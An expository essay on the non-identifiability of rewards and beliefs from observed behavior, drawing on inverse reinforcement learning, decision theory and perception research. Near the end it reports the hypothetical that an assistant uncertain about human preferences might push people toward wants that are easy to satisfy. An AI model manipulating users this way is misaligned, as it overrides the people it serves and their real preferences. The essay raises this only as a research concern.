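# Why a demonstrator's behavior cannot reveal rewards and beliefs together

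## What an observer has to infer from a demonstrator's behavior

People act on what they want and what they believe about the world, but an observer, such as an economist with purchase records or a learning system with video of a driver, sees only the actions. Economists have long tried to infer wants from actions, and machine learning researchers have studied their own version of the problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, since 2000. In both fields, many combinations of wants and beliefs would produce the same actions, so an observer who initially knows neither cannot infer either one from behavior alone.

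In an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks from their house to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew the closing time will infer that they like walks, while one who allows for ignorance will infer that they wanted a drink, and the walk fits both explanations equally well.

A system that only has to copy the walker can do so under either account. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that imitation can succeed without the demonstrator's true preferences. But the two accounts can predict different behavior in new conditions. If the walker learns that the café shuts at four, the first account still predicts a walk at five, while the second predicts an evening at home. Economists face this problem whenever a government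 considers a policy with no precedent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied. No record exists of what Danes buy under a low tax, so researchers estimated buyers' preferences and used them to calculate what Danes would buy. Acting on someone's behalf also requires the right account, since an assistant that mistook the walker for someone who loves walks would not make the coffee the walker wanted. Steinhardt and Evans worry about a much larger version of that mistake, because Stuart Russell and others have proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way for powerful AI systems to learn human values.

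### Rewards, signals and beliefs

The *demonstrator* is the person or agent whose behavior the *observer* watches. At each moment the world is in some *state* (the café is open, or it is closed) and the demonstrator takes an *action* (go out, stay home). A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ assigns each state and action a number for how much the demonstrator wants that outcome; economists call this utility. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that gives the demonstrator's action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding the reward function from the policy or a sample of actions from it. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

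In its standard form the problem comes with a generous assumption: the demonstrator knows the state. Steinhardt and Evans accept this for narrow tasks, such as picking favorite photos from a display, and reject it for most of what people do. Usually the state is hidden and the demonstrator has only a *signal* $z$ about it. The *observation model* $O(z\mid s)$ is the probability of each signal given the true state. The demonstrator starts from a *prior belief* $p(s)$ and, on receiving the signal, moves to a *posterior belief* by Bayes' rule:

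$$b(s\mid z)=\frac{p(s)\,O(z\mid s)}{\sum_{s'}p(s')\,O(z\mid s')}.$$

The value of an action is then the sum over states of posterior belief times reward:

$$V(a\mid z)=\sum_s b(s\mid z)\,r(s,a).$$

Suppose the walker thinks the café is 60% likely to be open, then checks a phone listing that shows "open" on 90% of the days when the café is open and 30% of the days when it is closed. If the listing shows "open", the walker's belief that the café is open rises to about 82%; otherwise it falls to about 18%. If a drink is worth 10, the walk is worth −2, and staying home is worth 0, then going out is worth about 6.2 after an "open" listing and about −0.2 without one. So the walker goes out only when the listing shows "open".

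The observer never sees the 6.2. A choice of $a$ over $a'$ reveals only a comparison:

$$\sum_s b(s\mid z)\,\bigl[r(s,a)-r(s,a')\bigr]\ \ge\ 0.$$

Noisy choices reveal somewhat more. In the model that Rawat and Rust survey, the demonstrator picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so the logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their values. The observer still learns only these differences. The same holds in problems with many steps, where an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows.

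A combination of reward, beliefs and decision rule is *compatible* if it produces exactly the observed behavior. A quantity is *identified* if it takes the same value in every compatible combination, and *partially identified* if the behavior only confines it to a set. More data of the same kind does not help with a quantity that is not identified, because the definition already assumes that the observer knows the complete policy. For example, an observer who knows the walker's two beliefs can confine the ratio of the walk's cost to the drink's worth to between 0.18 and 0.82. An observer who does not know them learns only that the ratio lies between the two beliefs, which is true of any ratio from 0 to 1 for some pair of beliefs. Belief and reward are multiplied in the value, so an increase in one can offset a decrease in the other. These bounds also assume that the walker picks the action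 with the higher value. If the observer doubts that, still more combinations are compatible.

Manski (2004) made the same complaint about his own profession in *Measuring Expectations*. He wrote that observed choices may fit many specifications of preferences and expectations, and that researchers commonly deal with this by assuming particular expectations. A footnote distinguishes two easily confused senses of "preference", one over outcomes and the other over actions. The walker's behavior reveals a preference over actions, for going out. But the observer wants to know the walker's preference over outcomes, and to infer that, the observer also needs to know the walker's beliefs.

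### What the record contains

How much an observer can learn about the beliefs depends on what the record holds besides the actions.

The least informative record contains only actions. With the numbers above, the walker goes out on 66 days in a hundred, and an observer with only that count cannot tell whether the variation comes from information, mood or chance. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and Treatment B to the rest, but the dataset omits blood pressure. An observer using a standard method might conclude that B is the better treatment and that 25% of the doctors err. The data fit equally well if the doctors made no errors and saw something that the dataset lacks. Benac and colleagues acknowledge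 that the choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors. They trust the doctors, and compute the smallest amount of missing information that would make the recorded decisions look optimal. This is a useful measure of how much the dataset might lack, but it cannot show that the doctors were competent, because the calculation assumes they were.

A better record pairs each action with the signal that the demonstrator received. The observer sees the phone listing as well as the walk, and so knows the policy. The observer still does not know what the walker believed after reading the listing, because that depends on the walker's prior and on how reliable the walker takes listings to be. Some methods take these beliefs as given. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extended inverse reinforcement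 learning to demonstrators who cannot see the full state. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), Choi and Kim's method uses records that pair actions with posterior beliefs, and checks whether each action is optimal at the given belief. An observer cannot record beliefs directly, so such records must be built from signals and an assumption about the prior and the observation model. The 2025 paper considers a setting where the observer does not know the demonstrator's observation model.

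A third kind of record pairs actions with the true state. The observer knows whether the café was open each day but never sees the phone. Over many days, this observer finds that the walker goes out on 90% of open days and 30% of closed ones, and can conclude that the walker had some information about the opening hours, though not what it was or how much the walker trusted it. An observer who sees the walker go out on a single closed day has no such pattern to use, and can easily assume the walker knew the café was closed and mistake a wish for coffee for a liking for walks. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns of a related error: when a model omits part of the state, the reward it learns can include the effects of the traveler's beliefs and constraints.

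### What stays ambiguous when the beliefs are known

An observer who knows exactly what the demonstrator believes still cannot identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this holds even with perfect information about optimal behavior. Most of the theory of inverse reinforcement learning concerns this smaller problem of inferring rewards when beliefs are known, and its results are a useful benchmark for the larger problem of inferring both.

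Ng and Russell worked out which rewards are compatible when the demonstrator knows the state and acts optimally. Let the reward depend only on the state, so that it is a vector $R$ with one number per state. Let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, let $P_\pi$ be the same table when the demonstrator follows policy $\pi$, and let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, be the factor by which the demonstrator discounts each further step. Then $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

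$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0.$$

The term $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the long-run value of each state under the policy, so the condition means that no single departure from the policy increases long-run value. These are linear inequalities in $R$, and a region of rewards satisfies them. The region always contains $R=0$, because any behavior is optimal for a demonstrator who is indifferent to everything.

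Some rewards in the region differ only in units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Adding a constant doesn't change which policies are optimal because it adds the same total to every policy, which requires that the demonstrator cannot change how long the episode lasts. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* states this condition explicitly. If a demonstrator is free to leave, adding a point per step to their reward may make them linger instead of heading for the exit.

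*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Choose any function $h$ of the state and replace the reward by

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}h(s')\,P_a(s,s')-h(s).$$

On average, the demonstrator receives a bonus for arriving in a state and loses it on leaving. Discounted to the same date, the bonus and the loss cancel, so over an endless run only $-h$ of the starting state remains, which no choice can affect. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that, apart from rescaling, such bonuses are the only changes to the reward certain to preserve the optimal policy when nothing else is known about the environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with a matching result for the noisy demonstrators of the exponential model. If the transition probabilities and the discount factor are fixed, any two rewards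 that yield the same choice probabilities differ by a potential.

Shaping can make predictions wrong when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability with which the demonstrator takes it. Someone who sets out for the café 80% of the time gets a reward of −0.22 for setting out and −1.61 for staying in. These numbers fit the behavior perfectly, and they are a shaped version of the true reward, with the demonstrator's long-run values as the potential. But they assign the value of the coffee to setting out. If the café moves, this reward is still higher for setting out toward the old address. In general, Rawat and Rust note, rewards that imply the same behavior under the old transition probabilities can imply different behavior under new ones.

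The remaining ambiguity comes from having seen too few environments. Amin and Singh describe a demonstrator in a maze who always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square y may also be mildly rewarding, with the demonstrator passing through y whenever doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. In a maze where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the demonstrator heads for y if y is also rewarding. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity *experimental* unidentifiability. They call the ambiguity of units, together with the all-zero reward, *representational* and regard it as superficial. Potential shaping of the kind given above counts as experimental, since changing the transition probabilities can expose it.

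An observer who can choose environments freely can remove the experimental part entirely. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the demonstrator's best and worst states by offering direct choices between pairs. For every other state, it then offers a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. If the worst state's reward is set to 0 and the best state's to 1, the state's reward is $1-\alpha$ at the $\alpha$ where the demonstrator switches. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. Without the freedom to choose environments, the errors can be large. In their simulated 10-by-10 mazes, where the best square was worth 10, the best method restricted to a single maze misestimated the reward of at least one square by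 more than 5.

The ambiguity between reward and belief is worse than any of these. A change of units alters no prediction, and well-chosen environments resolve the other ambiguities, but only if the observer is right about what the demonstrator believes. In the gamble procedure, the observer sets the odds and assumes that the demonstrator accepts them. Suppose a state is worth 0.5 to a demonstrator who suspects that the bad outcome is twice as likely as announced. This person switches at $\alpha=0.25$, and the observer records a value of 0.75. If another state is worth 0.6 and the demonstrator trusts the odds there, the observer ranks the two states in the wrong order. Repeating the procedure with finer odds still gives 0.75 for the first state.

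## How to build a second explanation of the same behavior

In the gamble procedure, the observer mistook a demonstrator's suspicion about the odds for a higher reward. An observer can also replace a difference in belief with a difference in reward on purpose. Given one explanation that fits a person's behavior, the observer can use a few lines of algebra to build another that assumes almost any prior belief and fits exactly as well.

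### Trading the prior against the reward

A demonstrator who maximizes expected reward takes, after each signal $z$, the action with the highest value $V(a\mid z)$. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for every action, so it cannot affect which action comes out on top. Without it, the choice is

$$a^*(z)=\arg\max_a\ \sum_s O(z\mid s)\,p(s)\,r(s,a).$$

The prior and the reward enter only as a product. Pick any positive number $w(s)$ for each state, multiply the reward in that state by it, and divide the prior by it:

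$$\tilde r(s,a)=w(s)\,r(s,a),\qquad \tilde p(s)=\frac{p(s)/w(s)}{\sum_{s'}p(s')/w(s')}.$$

The factors $w(s)$ cancel in every term of the sum. The only remaining difference from the original sum is the constant that makes $\tilde p$ add up to 1, which is the same for every action and every signal. A demonstrator with reward $\tilde r$ and prior $\tilde p$ therefore takes the same action as the original one after every signal.

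The observer can also choose the prior first. For any prior $\tilde p$ that gives positive probability to the same states as $p$, multiplying the reward in each state $s$ by $w(s)=p(s)/\tilde p(s)$ gives a reward that, together with $\tilde p$, explains the same behavior. So the behavior of a perfect maximizer does not rule out any such prior. The observer can also add to the reward any amount that depends only on the state, because this changes the expected value of every action equally.

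A second explanation can also change how the demonstrator interprets the signals. In *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014) study people who estimate a stimulus, such as the length of a time interval, from a noisy internal measurement. They note that, for a given measurement, multiplying the prior, the likelihood and the loss each by its own function of the stimulus leaves the best estimate unchanged as long as the product of the three functions is constant. There is less freedom across all measurements at once, because the probabilities of the possible signals must add up to 1 in each state. But a demonstrator can, within limits, consistently think that every signal overstates one of the states, and a different prior or reward can make up for that.

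### The umbrella

Someone decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day reduces the person's reward by $C$, getting wet reduces it by $L$, and the other two outcomes leave it unchanged. A forecast favors rain by 4 to 1 if it is four times as likely to appear before a rainy day as before a dry one. An observer who sees many years of forecasts and choices finds that this person carries the umbrella only when the forecast favors rain by more than 2 to 1.

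If the person's prior probability of rain is $p$ and the forecast favors rain by $\lambda$ to 1, carrying is better when $\lambda\,p\,L>(1-p)\,C$. A switch at $\lambda=2$ then means

$$\frac{p\,L}{(1-p)\,C}=\frac12 .$$

This is one equation for two unknowns, the prior and the ratio $L/C$. One solution is a prior of 0.3 with $L=7C/6$, which describes someone who expects rain on three days in ten and minds getting wet slightly more than carrying an umbrella for nothing. Another is a prior of 0.5 with $L=C/2$, which describes someone who expects rain on half of all days and minds getting wet half as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing. The factors $w=3/7$ for rain and $w=1$ for dry weather turn the first explanation into the second.

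The two people act the same way on every morning in the record, but they need different advice. Suppose it really rains on 30% of days. The person with the prior of 0.3 is already doing the right thing. The person with the prior of 0.5 overestimates the chance of rain and, given their own rewards, should take the umbrella only when the forecast favors rain by at least about 4.7 to 1. So when the forecast favors rain by 4 to 1, a well-informed assistant would tell the first person to take the umbrella and the second to leave it at home. The assistant can't tell from the record which of them it is working for.

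A third person who fits the record thinks that forecasters exaggerate rain. This person reads a forecast of 4 to 1 as only 2 to 1, and one of 2 to 1 as no information. If their prior is 0.5 and they consider getting wet as bad as carrying a useless umbrella ($L=C$), they too start carrying an umbrella at a stated 2 to 1. So even if an observer plainly assumes a prior of 0.5 and $L=C$, the observer's estimate of how far the person trusts the forecast follows from the record only if both assumptions are right.

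### State-dependent utility

Economists reached the same algebra while trying to infer beliefs from bets. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if a person's choices satisfy his axioms, some utility function and a single probability distribution reproduce them. As Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, the distribution is unique only among explanations in which an outcome is worth the same in every state. If the observer allows *state-dependent utility*, meaning a reward whose scale changes with the state, any distribution that gives positive probability to the same states also fits the choices.

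Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, writes the alternatives to a utility $u_s$ and a belief $\mu$ as

$$\tilde u_s=\alpha_s+\beta\,\frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\,u_s,$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is the new belief, $\beta$ is any positive number and $\alpha_s$ is any number for each state. The ratio of beliefs is the factor $w(s)$ from above, and $\alpha_s$ is the amount that depends only on the state.

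His example is a man paralyzed by Guillain-Barré syndrome who may or may not recover. The man's wife is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance contract that costs \$10,000 and pays out \$100,000 if he stays paralyzed. With the contract, she would gain \$90,000 if he stays paralyzed and lose \$10,000 if he recovers. If she is risk-neutral and a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she loves her husband, and may value money more in a future where they can enjoy it together. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her in that future, the same indifference implies that she thinks he has an 82% chance of recovery.

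How much this matters depends on how much the value of money can plausibly vary. Tsakas gives the wife a belief of 10% in a later version of the example. To reconcile that with the insurance contract, a dollar would have to be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't, which is hard to believe. An observer who is sure that this ratio lies between 1 and 2 would know her belief to within about eight percentage points. But her choices don't reveal the ratio, so the observer has to get that confidence from another source.

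The example goes back to letters between Robert Aumann and Savage, which Jacques Drèze published in 1987. Savage admitted that the problem was serious but said he was ["willing to live with it until something better comes along"]. Drèze, who had been working on the problem since 1961, held that an observer can pin down someone's subjective probability of an event only if that person can influence the event. In 1983, Edi Karni and colleagues proposed adding hypothetical choices in which the probabilities are given. In 2008, Karni described state-independent utility as a convention that the axioms do not imply and that does not affect choice. Tsakas proposes inferring the wife's belief from her bets on a related event in which she has no separate stake.

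Savage's axioms do not test for state-dependent utility, even though some of them require a person's preferences to be the same in every state. Tsakas calls the belief that they do a widespread misconception. When choices satisfy the axioms, a state-independent utility can explain them, but the person's actual utility may still depend on the state. The wife's choices, for example, satisfy the axioms even if money is worth twice as much to her when her husband recovers.

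Baccelli gives an example from Schervish and colleagues in which the inferred probability depends on the currency. Suppose a person is indifferent between winning a dollar if an event happens and winning a dollar if it does not. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person either way infers that the event has a probability of one half. Now suppose that a dollar buys one euro if the event happens and half a euro if it does not. The person is then indifferent between two euros if it happens and one euro if it does not. An observer who assumes that a euro is worth the same either way infers a probability of one third. Both explanations assume state-independent utility and fit every choice the person makes.

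Probabilities inferred by assuming state-independent utility correctly predict a person's bets on the same events, whether or not they match what the person believes. Some theorists therefore treat the assumption as a convenient normalization and think the possible mismatch doesn't matter, as Tsakas (2022) describes in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*. But an investor who asks a real estate expert about future prices wants to use the expert's belief, and doesn't care whether the expert will buy a house. Hidden stakes make the problem worse. An expert who already owns several houses has a reason to bet on falling prices as insurance, and an observer who doesn't know about the houses will mistake the bet for pessimism.

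An economist can assume that money is worth the same in every state, because money can arrive in any of them. But a person gets wet only when it rains and carries an umbrella for nothing only when it is dry, so assuming that each outcome has a fixed value does not restrict $L/C$. The umbrella observer needs some other way to compare how bad the two outcomes are.

### Ignorance or noise

The people above always take the best action given their beliefs. An observer who allows for mistakes also faces ambiguity about where the mistakes come from.

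Suppose the observer sees each day's weather and whether the person carried an umbrella, but never sees a forecast. The person carried it on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. One explanation is that they follow a forecast that is right 80% of the time and make no errors of their own. With a prior of 0.5 for rain, this explanation works as long as neither mistake, going without an umbrella in the rain or carrying one on a dry day, is more than four times as bad as the other.

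Another explanation is that the person knows the weather perfectly but chooses noisily. In the exponential model, which machine learning researchers call *softmax*, an action of value $V$ has weight $e^{V/\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise. On a rainy day carrying costs nothing and leaving the umbrella costs $L$, so

$$P(\text{carry}\mid\text{rain})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-L/\sigma}},\qquad P(\text{carry}\mid\text{dry})=\frac{1}{1+e^{C/\sigma}}.$$

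These equal 80% and 20% when $L=C=\sigma\ln 4$, or about 1.39 units of noise.

The two explanations imply that different changes would help. A perfect forecast would raise the first person's rate on rainy days from 80% to 100% but would not change the second person's, because they already know the weather. Doubling both costs would leave the first person at 80%, because their errors come from the forecast, but the second person would take more care and reach 94%.

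Both kinds of explanation are available for any record of this type in which every action sometimes occurs in every state. Let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the frequency of action $a$ in state $s$. The logarithmic reward from the café example, $\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ in units of noise, supplies the fully informed softmax demonstrator. For a perfect maximizer, imagine a private signal that recommends action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, and let $b(s\mid a)$ be the posterior belief after that recommendation. Now give the demonstrator the reward $r(s,a)=\ln b(s\mid a)$. Following the recommendation is optimal, because for any other action $a'$

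$$\sum_s b(s\mid a)\ln b(s\mid a)\ \ge\ \sum_s b(s\mid a)\ln b(s\mid a').$$

Gibbs's inequality implies that nobody can expect a higher logarithmic score by reporting a belief they do not hold. The recipe again gives $L=C=\ln 4$ for the umbrella with a prior of 0.5. The ignorant person and the noisy one can therefore have the same costs and differ only in the source of their errors.

Researchers who use the same softmax formula disagree about what its randomness represents. In the econometric models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always take the action that is best for them, but their choices look random because the observer cannot see part of the reward. Much of inverse reinforcement learning instead gives the demonstrator a direct preference for randomizing. An early Bayesian method, by Ramachandran and Amir, treats the randomness as error. Rawat and Rust also mention a result that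 links softmax to ignorance. Matejka and McKay (2015) showed that people who give up some reward to get information, in an amount measured by entropy, and then choose optimally also produce softmax probabilities. So people whose choices follow the softmax curve are not necessarily making mistakes.

### Counting the unknowns

When choices have later consequences, the demonstrator also has beliefs about where each action leads. In a problem with 3 states and 2 actions, the reward function has 6 numbers, one for each pair of state and action. For each pair, the demonstrator has a belief about which state comes next, which takes 2 free numbers because the three probabilities must add up to 1. These beliefs add 12 unknowns, and the discount factor brings the total to 19. An observer who knows the policy completely has only 3 numbers, the probability of the first action in each state.

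Rawat and Rust count $1+|S|(|A|-1)+|S|^2|A|$ unknowns for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, which comes to 22 here. They include all 3 probabilities for each pair of state and action, though the third follows from the other two, and they count one reward fewer in each state, as if the reward of one action were already fixed. Neither difference affects the conclusion. The gap between the number of unknowns and the number of choice probabilities widens quickly as states are added, because the number of beliefs grows with the square of the number of states. If we count every reward and leave out the probabilities that follow from the others, 10 states and 2 actions give 201 unknowns but only 10 choice probabilities.

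Counting alone proves little, since a single equation can sometimes fix several unknowns. In this case an explicit construction confirms it. Let the demonstrator be a softmax chooser with a noise scale of 1, let $q(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that they assign to reaching state $s'$, and let $\gamma$ be their discount factor. Choose $q$ and $\gamma$ freely, choose any long-run value $U(s)$ for each state, and set

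$$r(s,a)=\ln\pi(a\mid s)+U(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}q(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s').$$

Adding the discounted value the demonstrator expects from the next state cancels the last term, so the value of each action is $\ln\pi(a\mid s)+U(s)$. Applying softmax to these values gives exactly $\pi$. The observer could choose 16 numbers (12 beliefs, 3 long-run values and a discount factor), which together with the 3 choice probabilities determined the rewards. An observer who wants a unique answer must get those 16 numbers from assumptions or other data.

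If the beliefs and the discount factor stay fixed and only $U$ varies, the construction gives the potential shaping that remains when beliefs are known. Varying the beliefs has a more drastic effect, because the belief an observer assumes can determine whether someone seems to like or dislike walking. Suppose again that someone sets out for the café 80% of the time, so that going out is worth 1.39 more to them than staying in. Suppose also that finding the café open is worth 10 more than anything else that could follow, and that the discount factor is 0.9. If they think there is a 50% chance that the café is open, the chance of coffee is worth 4.5, so the walk itself must cost about 3.1. If they think there is a 10% chance, it is worth only 0.9, so the walk must be a pleasure worth about 0.5.

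### Where the construction stops

The rescaling factors $w(s)$ are positive, so they never reverse the order of two actions within a state. Both umbrella owners prefer to have the umbrella when it rains and to be without it when it is dry. The rescaling changes how much the rainy days count relative to the dry ones.

If an action is worse than some alternative in every state, it has a lower expected reward under every belief, so no belief can make it the best choice. The same holds for an action that is worse in every state than a random mixture of alternatives. Suppose that $L=C=1$ and that wearing a raincoat gives a loss of 0.6 in any weather. The raincoat is better than the umbrella on dry days and better than going without either on rainy ones. But tossing a coin between those two alternatives gives an average loss of 0.5 in either kind of weather, so no belief about rain makes the raincoat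 the best option. An observer who sees someone wear it can conclude that an odd belief about the weather alone doesn't explain the choice. However, the observer must already know the losses, at least roughly, to use this argument. Otherwise, a simpler explanation is that the person likes the raincoat.

The algebra also depends on the demonstrator judging options by expected utility, the sum of probabilities times rewards. Economists have proposed other rules, such as judging each option by its worst case across several probability distributions. Baccelli argues that, under some assumptions, such models are less exposed to the problem than expected utility is. Tsakas reports that the problem disappears under some of these rules and persists under others. These results are of little help to an observer who does not know which rule the demonstrator follows.

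Two explanations that imply the same behavior under perfect choice can imply different behavior when choices are noisy. The rescaling preserves the order of the actions after each signal but changes the gap between their expected rewards, and softmax probabilities depend on that gap. Let $C=1$ and the noise scale be 1, and take a forecast that favors rain by 4 to 1. The owner with the prior of 0.3 then thinks rain is 63% likely, and carrying is better by 0.37. The owner with the prior of 0.5 thinks it is 80% likely, and carrying is better by 0.20. The first carries the umbrella on 59.1% of such mornings and the second on 55.0%. An observer could tell these rates apart, but would need several hundred mornings with that same forecast.

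If the observer does not know the noise scale, one forecast is not enough to tell the owners apart. An owner with a prior of 0.5 and a noise scale of 0.54 would also carry the umbrella on 59.1% of those mornings. A second forecast that favors neither rain nor dry weather helps, because the owner with the prior of 0.3 then carries the umbrella 41.3% of the time and the owner with the prior of 0.5 carries it 38.7% of the time.

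All of this assumes that softmax correctly describes the noise. Suppose instead that each morning both owners misjudge the forecast's strength by a random factor, then take the best action given what they read. Both still carry whenever the forecast seems to favor rain by more than 2 to 1, so they carry equally often at every strength of forecast, and the observer can no longer tell them apart with any amount of data. The apparent evidence about the prior came from an assumption about what form the errors take, and one person's choices rarely determine that form.

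Studies of perception use similar assumptions to recover people's priors. Acerbi and colleagues simulate experiments on timing and on the perception of speed, and find that in the speed task the prior and noise can be recovered fairly well. But their model assumes that the loss depends only on the difference between the estimate and the true value, measured on an internal scale. An error of a given size on that scale then incurs the same loss for every stimulus, which rules out the factor $w(s)$, much as state-independent utility does in economics. *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2026) reports that Bayesian models in this field very often assume a quadratic cost and a bell-shaped prior, although several studies point to costs of other shapes. If the assumed cost is wrong, the inferred prior can be distorted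 in a way that compensates, so the model can still fit the data well.

### Switching between matched priors and costs

An experimenter who controls both the prior and the cost can use the ambiguity. In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) built different prior–cost pairs for which the same behavior is optimal. They call these pairs *metamers*, vision scientists' word for different mixtures of light that look the same. They wanted to know whether people keep separate internal models of the prior and the cost, as Bayesian theory holds, or just learn by trial and error what works.

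Steady behavior cannot answer this, since it should be the same under either pair. Sohn and Jazayeri therefore examined what happens when the experiment switches from one pair to its metamer. The umbrella example illustrates why a switch could be informative. Suppose someone with $L=7C/6$ moves from a town where it rains on 30% of days to one where it rains on half of them and getting wet costs only $C/2$. The best rule in both towns is to carry when the forecast favors rain by more than 2 to 1. Someone who has learned only the rule has no reason to change anything. Someone who tracks the rain and the costs separately might notice the change in rain first. With the new prior and the old cost, they would start carrying even when the forecast slightly favored dry weather. Once they learned the new cost, they would return to the old rule.

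Sohn and Jazayeri ran this kind of test on two tasks that researchers had explained with Bayesian theory. In one, people judged time intervals, and their responses to the switch supported the Bayesian account. In the other, a visuomotor rotation task, people had to correct for a rotation between their hand movements and what they saw, and the results did not support it. An observer could still have found a prior and a cost function that fit behavior in the rotation task well, even if the participants used neither.

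## How much wider the ambiguity becomes when rationality is also unknown

An observer who doubts that people maximize expected reward, perhaps after seeing the results of the rotation task, must infer how people choose actions as well as their rewards and beliefs. If the observer assumes nothing about how people choose, their behavior doesn't rule out any reward.

### Every reward fits some planner

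Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this step the *planner*. A planner $f$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it includes all of a person's rationality, biases and ignorance. A planner and a reward $r$ are compatible with the policy $\pi$ when $f(r)=\pi$. They assume a well-informed observer who knows the environment and the complete policy.

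By their Theorem 1, for any policy $\pi$ and any reward $r$ there is a planner with $f(r)=\pi$. The proof takes one line: let $f$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward. (A second half of the theorem adds that any policy a given planner can produce comes from at least one reward, which is true by definition.)

The person in the umbrella example carries one only when the forecast favors rain by more than 2 to 1. Under the theorem, this person could love getting wet or care only about the price of copper, because their planner returns the 2-to-1 rule for either reward.

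An observer who knows the planner can narrow down the reward much further. In Skalse and Abate's framework, rewards fall into groups that produce the same behavior under a known planner, and the observer can at least find the right group. An observer who doesn't know the planner can't rule out the constant planner, which puts every reward into a single group. Watching the demonstrator in new environments doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Amin and Singh could learn about a demonstrator by moving the walls of a maze because they assumed it would act optimally in each new maze. Without that assumption, the observer only sees more of the policy, which a constant planner could also return.

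Armstrong and Mindermann single out three compatible pairs that anyone can build from the policy alone, and call them *degenerate*. The first combines the constant planner with a reward of zero everywhere, and describes someone who wants nothing and follows the policy anyway. The second combines a *greedy* planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward $r_\pi$ that is 1 for the action the policy picks and 0 for any other. This person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. The third uses the reward $-r_\pi$ and a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so it describes someone who hates everything they do and always picks the worst action available.

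This kind of reversal works on any pair. Define the negated planner by $(-f)(r)=f(-r)$. Then

$$(-f)(-r)=f(r)=\pi .$$

Two minus signs would turn a perfect account of a person's tastes and biases into one in which every taste is reversed but the person still acts in exactly the same way.

### How badly an assistant could do

An assistant trying to serve this person must choose its own policy. Its *regret* is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the person's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound on this regret from a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about learning from corrupted rewards. For any policy the assistant picks, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

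A reward and its negative are enough to show why. Write $V_r^\pi$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under $r$, and $V_r^*$ for the best achievable total. Reversing the reward reverses the total, so $V_{-r}^\pi=-V_r^\pi$, and the regrets of $\pi$ under the two rewards add up to

$$(V_r^*-V_r^\pi)+(V_{-r}^*-V_{-r}^\pi)=V_r^*+V_{-r}^*=\max_{\pi'}V_r^{\pi'}-\min_{\pi'}V_r^{\pi'} .$$

The right-hand side is the largest regret any policy can have under $r$, so at least one of the two regrets on the left must be half of it or more. Applying this to the reward with the largest possible regret gives the bound.

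Suppose the assistant chooses once between two options, each worth between −1 and 1 to the person. Picking either one risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and the assistant can't do better, however long it has watched the person.

The choice of pair also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. An observer can say that the person is rational and that people who have seen the advertisement want the product, or that the person's wants never changed and the advertisement overrode their planning. Both accounts fit the person's behavior, because the full policy already includes what the person does after seeing the advertisement. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an assistant that gives even a small probability to the first kind of account may calculate that it does best by pushing people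 toward wants that are easy to satisfy.

### Beliefs as a restricted set of planners

If a person maximizes expected reward, their prior and observation model determine one planner, apart from how they break ties. This planner picks the action with the highest expected reward after each signal. An observer who is unsure only about the person's beliefs is therefore choosing among planners of this form. Armstrong and Mindermann mention in a footnote that their setup also covers hidden states, so the belief ambiguity is a special case of the ambiguity they describe.

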